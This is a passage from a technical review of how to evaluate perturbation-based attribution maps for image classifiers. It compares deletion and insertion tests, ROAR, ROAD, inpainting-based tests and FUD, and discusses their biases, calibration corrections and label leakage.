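Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, propose an even more restricted correction called ReCalX. It divides the logits by a temperature T that depends on the fraction of the image hidden. They fit the temperatures to the true labels, so that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with zero filler, this reduced the largest calibration error at any hiding level from 0.418 to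 0.013. A single temperature fitted on intact pictures reduced it only to 0.181, and it increased the error for a vision transformer.

ReCalX never changes the predicted class, so a ResNet that mistakes a masked flatworm for a crossword puzzle will still do so, but with less confidence. ReCalX's success shows that some of the distortion in ImageNet classifiers is overconfidence that a few numbers can correct. It does not show that the shift towards predicting mazes and crosswords is equally easy to undo. Sridhar and colleagues do not test MCal on ImageNet, where that shift is best documented.

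### Is it still the same classifier?

The usual objection to these methods, especially retraining, is that they explain a different model from the one in use. Jain and colleagues note that a retrained network was trained by a substantially different procedure, so findings about it may not hold for the original. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite this as a reason to prefer layer masking, which keeps the original weights. Decker and colleagues worry that even correcting the outputs could distort the behaviour being explained.

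Decker and colleagues allow only corrections that preserve the information in the outputs about the true label. Dividing by a temperature meets this condition, but so would swapping the probabilities of "cat" and "dog", which would make the explanation meaningless. ReCalX protects the original behaviour because it also keeps the order of the classes.

Sridhar and colleagues suggest a more direct response, deploying the corrected classifier so that the model in use is also the one explained. In their tests, this did not reduce accuracy on intact images. A hospital that must get approval for each new software version may find this less attractive than a researcher would.

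The objection itself can also be questioned, because every way of hiding a region, even a black patch, adds something to the classifier or its input. It seems reasonable to require at least that the addition not change the output on intact pictures. Token dropping and layer masking meet this requirement exactly, because they run the original computation when nothing is hidden. MCal can meet it if it leaves intact pictures uncorrected, but a retrained network generally cannot.

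Even if a retrained network agrees exactly with the original on intact images, its attributions may not describe the original. For example, a retrained ResNet can recognise a flatworm from scattered fragments that the original could not use. An attribution that credits one of those fragments describes an ability the original lacks. Whether this matters depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer who expects mud on the camera lens needs to know how the deployed network responds to dark patches, so the original network's outputs on masked images are the right ones to use.

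## How can one tell whether a correction has improved the attributions?

Nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary photograph, so most studies test a new map by hiding the regions it scores highest and running the classifier again. But like top-k ablation, this test replaces the hidden regions with filler, so it can be affected by the same artefact and favour a map that relies on the same filler.

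### Deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two standard tests together with RISE. The deletion test, a form of pixel flipping, sets pixels to zero in decreasing order of attribution, a fixed number at a time, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve, and lower is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better.

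Suppose a map ranks the regions in the dog example in the order head, body, grass. Deleting them in that order takes the probability of "dog" from 0.90 to 0.20, then to 0.10 and 0.10. The average heights of the three segments of the curve are 0.55, 0.15 and 0.10, so the area under it, which is their mean, is 0.267. Restoring the regions in the same order, starting from a grey image instead of a blurred one for simplicity, gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, with an area of 0.433.

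Now suppose that the classifier doesn't need the grass, but that greying it out makes the picture look so odd that the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.05. An attribution method that greys out one region at a time would give the grass 0.85, the head 0.70 and the body 0.50. In a deletion test with grey filler, removing the regions in that order would give an area of 0.25, the lowest and therefore best of the six possible orders. With a filler that left the probability at 0.90 when only the grass was removed, the same order would score 0.533.

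Petsiuk and colleagues chose a constant colour rather than blur for deletion because they wanted to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, and a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. But *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the fall in deletion curves partly to lost information and partly to the unfamiliar images that deletion creates.

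On a ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and LIME scored 0.122, where lower is better. RISE had an advantage because it sets hidden pixels to zero, as the deletion test does. RISE also did better on insertion, with 0.727 against 0.694, where higher is better. This result is more convincing because the insertion test uses a blurred picture to fill hidden pixels, and neither method does. The choice of test can also change how large an improvement looks. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) reports that a corrected version of RISE lowered the ordinary deletion score by 13.8% and the score on the paper's own variant of the test by 25.0%.

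Researchers still rely on these tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses both to compare attribution methods, as does *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which adds several of the alternatives below.

### Retraining on the damaged pictures

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test picture with the average colour, varying the share replaced from 10% to 90%. They then trained five networks from scratch on the altered pictures for each setting and measured their accuracy. Because these networks were trained on pictures containing the filler, a large fall in accuracy suggests that the replaced pixels were informative.

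When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar. By this retraining test, several popular gradient-based methods were no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Hooker and colleagues did not test LIME, SHAP or RISE.

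They checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, generated as

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with the label depending on whether z > 0

Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features carry information about the label. Removing features in the order given by a ranking that put these four last still made accuracy fall quickly when the model was not retrained. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone, and Hooker and colleagues concluded that ROAR had correctly identified a bad ranking.

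The ranking is bad only as a description of the data. All 16 features share the noise η, and a linear model can use the other twelve to estimate and subtract that noise. The original model generally gives those twelve nonzero weights, so removing them harms its predictions.

The same problem can make ROAR give a wrong map a better score than a correct one. Suppose a classifier meant to find aircraft responds only to open sky, which matches the label in 90% of pictures. A correct map ranks the sky first. If we remove the sky from every picture and retrain, the new network learns to use the aircraft and reaches 100% accuracy, so the correct map scores poorly. A map that wrongly ranks the aircraft first scores better, because a network retrained without the aircraft reaches only 90%. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the pictures, which may differ from what the original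 classifier used.

### When the mask gives away the answer

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

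They describe the leak in terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a class C, a mask M and a filled picture x′,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side largely determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. If a fixed colour makes the mask easy to infer from the picture, the last term is close to zero and does not cancel the mask's information.

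ROAD (remove and debias) makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a value of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.5. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averages.

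Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most relevant pixels first, and compared this with the ranking from removing the least relevant first. When they replaced the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. With ROAD's filler, it was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Because retraining hardly changed the rankings with this filler, they dropped it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

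Agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are right, because they may share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that ROAR and ROAD both tend to favor blurred attribution maps. Blurring a map slightly, without using the image or the classifier, cannot add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Smoothing had already helped one method in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021).

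A likely reason is that a blurred map removes connected areas, while a noisy one leaves scattered pixels from which a network can infer the rest. Song and colleagues removed a random half of each photograph in a set of bird images and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2% when they formed one rectangle, although neither choice of pixels depended on a classifier.

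Blurring can still make a map more accurate by averaging out noise, so some of these improvements may be real. But one can't tell from a better ROAR or ROAD score whether a map is more accurate or merely smoother. This is a bigger problem when comparing LIME with a method that scores single pixels than when comparing two fillers in LIME with the same superpixels.

### Combining the two orders of removal

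Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, keep the original classifier and try to make the result less dependent on the filler. Their measure, symmetric relevance gain, combines the curve for removing the most influential regions first with the curve for removing the least influential first. A good attribution map should produce a large gap between the two curves. They report consistent rankings of attribution methods across 40 ways of filling the removed regions.

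Subtracting one area from the other explains part of this success. At each step, both curves come from pictures with the same number of hidden regions, so the subtraction cancels any error that depends only on that number, but not errors that depend on which regions are hidden. In the example where greying out the grass lowers the probability to 0.05, the ranking that starts with the grass has areas of 0.25 and 0.333, a gap of 0.083. The ranking of head, body and grass has areas of 0.267 and 0.283, a gap of 0.017, so the wrong map still scores higher. Consistent rankings across fillers are good evidence that a result is not an artefact of one colour, but different fillers can share a fault.

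### Repainting the important regions

Another approach is to use an inpainter in the test itself. *IBO* (2024) does this for microscope images of tissue, using a diffusion model to fill the hidden regions. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* proposes stratified inpainting, which asks for specific new content:

1. Average the attribution map over patches and mask the top 10% to 50% of them.
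2. Ask Stable Diffusion to fill the masked patches with the class that the classifier ranked second for the original picture.
3. Give a score of zero unless the classifier now ranks that class first.
4. If it does, make a new attribution map for that class. The score is the share of its highest-scoring pixels that lie in the repainted patches or already scored highly for the class before.

The target class guards against predictions such as "jigsaw puzzle", which a standard deletion test would count as a success. To compare the tests, the researchers rescaled each test's scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance of real attribution methods from a random map. For a ResNet-50, the distance was 0.49 with stratified inpainting, 0.43 with blur, 0.26 with deletion and 0.22 with the mean colour. For a vision transformer, blur and mean colour did about as well as inpainting.

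A large distance from a random map is desirable, but that distance may have little to do with the classifier. Stable Diffusion can generate a convincing object more easily in one connected area than in scattered patches, so the test probably favours compact maps whether or not they are correct. It ranked the smooth maps of Grad-CAM and FullGrad highest for convolutional networks, while the older tests favoured the scattered maps of SmoothGrad. Step 4 also uses the attribution method being tested to help compute that method's score.

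The 22 participants in one study overwhelmingly preferred the maps that stratified inpainting ranked highest. This supports the maps' plausibility, but the participants could not know what the network used. Stable Diffusion's gaps also limited the test to 661 of the 1,000 classes for the ResNet.

### FUD

Zhu and colleagues use a diffusion model too, but try to prevent it from adding evidence for the predicted class. Their test, FUD (Faithfulness Under the Distribution), works as follows:

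1. Keep the pixels with the highest attributions and replace the others with random noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to move the picture step by step towards the data manifold, restoring the kept pixels after every step.
3. In the last 5% of the steps, also change the picture in the direction that lowers the classifier's probability for the predicted class y.
4. Record the classifier's confidence in y, then repeat with fewer pixels kept. A good map should keep the confidence high.

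In symbols, a late step is

x_{t−1} = x_t + c [ ∇ ln P(x_t) − ∇ ln P(y | x_t) ] + √(2c) · ε

where t counts down to zero, c is the step size and ε is random noise. Early steps leave out the second gradient, because the classifier's output on a noisy picture is unreliable. (The published pseudocode has this condition the wrong way round.)

For a ResNet-50, the energy detector easily recognised the blacked-out images of a deletion test (AUROC 0.897) but did much worse on FUD's images (0.686). Its AUROC on ROAD's images, which are filled in with simple averages, was 0.712, so most of the reduction did not require a diffusion model.

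Zhu and colleagues also used Kendall's τ to measure how steadily confidence fell. It is 1 if confidence falls at every step and about 0 if confidence goes up and down without a trend. For Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a reference picture to the original, τ rose from 0.22 with the standard test to 0.69 with FUD. They take the smoother curves as a sign that FUD is the more reliable test.

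But a smooth curve doesn't show that the map is right, because almost any ranking can produce one. In the original dog example, the worst possible ranking removes the grass first, then the body, then the head. The probabilities are 0.90, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, which gives a perfect τ of 1. A jagged curve does suggest that something is wrong with the filler or the map.

The picture-quality measures reported for FUD are harder to accept as evidence of better attributions, because they compare each filled picture with the original. A filler that restored everything it was supposed to hide would get a perfect score. With Integrated Gradients and half the pixels hidden, FUD's pictures had a structural similarity of 0.948 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Their signal-to-noise ratio of 34 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 5 brightness levels out of 255, so hiding half the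 pixels had removed very little of the picture.

The likely cause is that the hidden pixels were scattered among visible ones. If so, almost any scattered half of the pixels would keep the classifier's confidence high, and FUD could favour scattered maps just as ROAR favours smooth ones. Scoring a random map would test this, but the comparison's eleven methods include no random control.

Step 3 raises a different problem, because it pushes the pictures away from what the visible regions make likely. Let f(X) be the probability of the predicted class. If the diffusion process followed the late-step formula exactly and ran to completion, it would draw pictures in proportion to P(x)/f(x). The average output would then be

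1 / E[ 1/f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The formula gives the harmonic mean of the outputs, while the conditional value function gives their ordinary mean. Suppose the aircraft detector outputs 0.99 when there is an aircraft and 0.01 when there isn't. If only the sky is visible, the conditional value is 0.89, but the formula gives 0.09. FUD's actual shift is probably smaller, because it applies the push only near the end.

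Zhu and colleagues have a good reason to push the classifier's output down, since inpainters sometimes add new evidence for the class. But the gradient they use comes from the classifier being tested, so following it can also produce tiny changes that lower the output without removing any visible evidence. They acknowledge that these adversarial effects would make the test unstable if it kept only unimportant pixels.

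FUD changes the ranking of attribution methods considerably. The method with the best insertion score, 0.568, had the second-lowest FUD score. Without knowing the correct attributions, one cannot tell which of the two tests gave the wrong result for this method.

### Maps that hide the evidence against a class

A surrogate trained on random masks avoids most of these difficulties with fillers, but a map can still be rated too highly. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) examined tests that show a surrogate only the highest-scoring features and record the probability it gives to the correct label.

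LIME, SHAP and most other methods explain one class at a time. If a researcher asks for an explanation of the correct class, features that count against that class get low scores and stay hidden. The surrogate then becomes more confident in the right answer than it would be with all the features. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath call this label leakage. In their example, a hospital note includes the phrase "denies chest pain". The patient's chance of readmission might be 55% given the whole note, but appear to be 80% if "denies" is hidden.

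Leakage occurs because the surrogate treats the hidden features as randomly chosen, when the choice depended on the label. Leakage does not depend on the shape of the mask, and a better filler would not prevent it.

As an alternative, they propose distribution-aware methods, which try to preserve the probabilities of all the classes. One of them, SHAP-KL, calculates Shapley values for

v(S) = −D( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) )

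where D is the KL divergence and the surrogate supplies both sets of probabilities. A region gets a high score if showing it brings the probabilities closer to those for the full picture, even if it counts against the most likely class.

One study compared seven class-dependent methods and three distribution-aware ones on retinal photographs, heart recordings and hospital discharge notes. On all three datasets, many of the class-dependent methods did better with some of the features than with all of them when they explained the correct label. The two distribution-aware methods included in this test hardly ever did, and the small exceptions must come from errors in the surrogate.

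Explaining the predicted class instead prevents leakage of the correct label on average, though a map can still make the predicted class look too likely. The results of that comparison were mixed. The table gives the average log-probability of the correct label for the retinal photographs and discharge notes. Values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Type | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
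|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL | distribution-aware | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| SHAP-KL | distribution-aware | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| LIME | class-dependent | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | class-dependent | −1.598 | −0.615 |

FastSHAP-KL did clearly best on the photographs, but SHAP-KL was no better than LIME or SHAP. Its advantage therefore can't come from distribution-awareness alone.

Class-dependent maps are also the right choice for some questions, such as which regions raised the score for "freight car" and which lowered it. For these questions, it is not a problem if an insertion curve rises above the original probability, but the rise does not show that the visible regions contain more information than the whole image.

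### Tests with known answers

Planting a watermark in the pictures lets one test a correction without deleting parts of them, but a high attribution score for the watermark proves little by itself, as the 2026 study of cats and dogs found. A correction has helped if, on the same test pictures, it widens the gap in watermark attribution between a network that relies on the watermark and one that doesn't.

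The size of the correct difference depends on the value function. If a watermark usually appears with dogs, conditional filling should give the dog some of the watermark's credit, because the dog makes the watermark more likely. A correction that moved the attribution maps closer to the conditional values could therefore lower the watermark's score.

Researchers can settle the question with synthetic data when they know both the distribution and the model, because they can then calculate the correct scores and measure the error directly. The artificial birds that Hesse and colleagues rendered are closer to photographs. Neither test can show that an inpainter works equally well on real photographs, where the hidden content is much more varied.

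### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether an inpainter improves LIME, we should compare it with grey filling using the same superpixels and masks, then evaluate both sets of maps with several fillers, including at least one that neither version used. If the grey-filled version scores better when the test uses grey and the inpainted version scores better when the test uses inpainting, each advantage comes only from using the same filler as the test.

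A random control should be as coarse as the real attribution maps. One can make such a control by shuffling the scores among a picture's superpixels or by using the map of another photograph. Scattered random pixels are unsuitable because Song and colleagues' rectangles, which used no knowledge of the classifier, did far better than scattered pixels.

One must also check that the object is gone. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling superpixels with their own mean colour hid less from a classifier than filling them all with any single colour, especially when the superpixels were small. Agarwal and Nguyen's hidden-bird test can check this for each filler, preferably with a second, separately trained classifier. With a conditional filler, the classifier should usually score above chance even when the bird is gone, because the scenery makes some birds more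 likely than others.

A study should state its value function, as Sarpong and Commey ask in their ten-item reporting checklist, and choose tests that match it. A deletion test with grey filler can show whether a map predicts the effect of grey patches. To test a conditional map, one could check how well its scores predict the model's average output over many independent fillings, using a generator that was not used to make the map.
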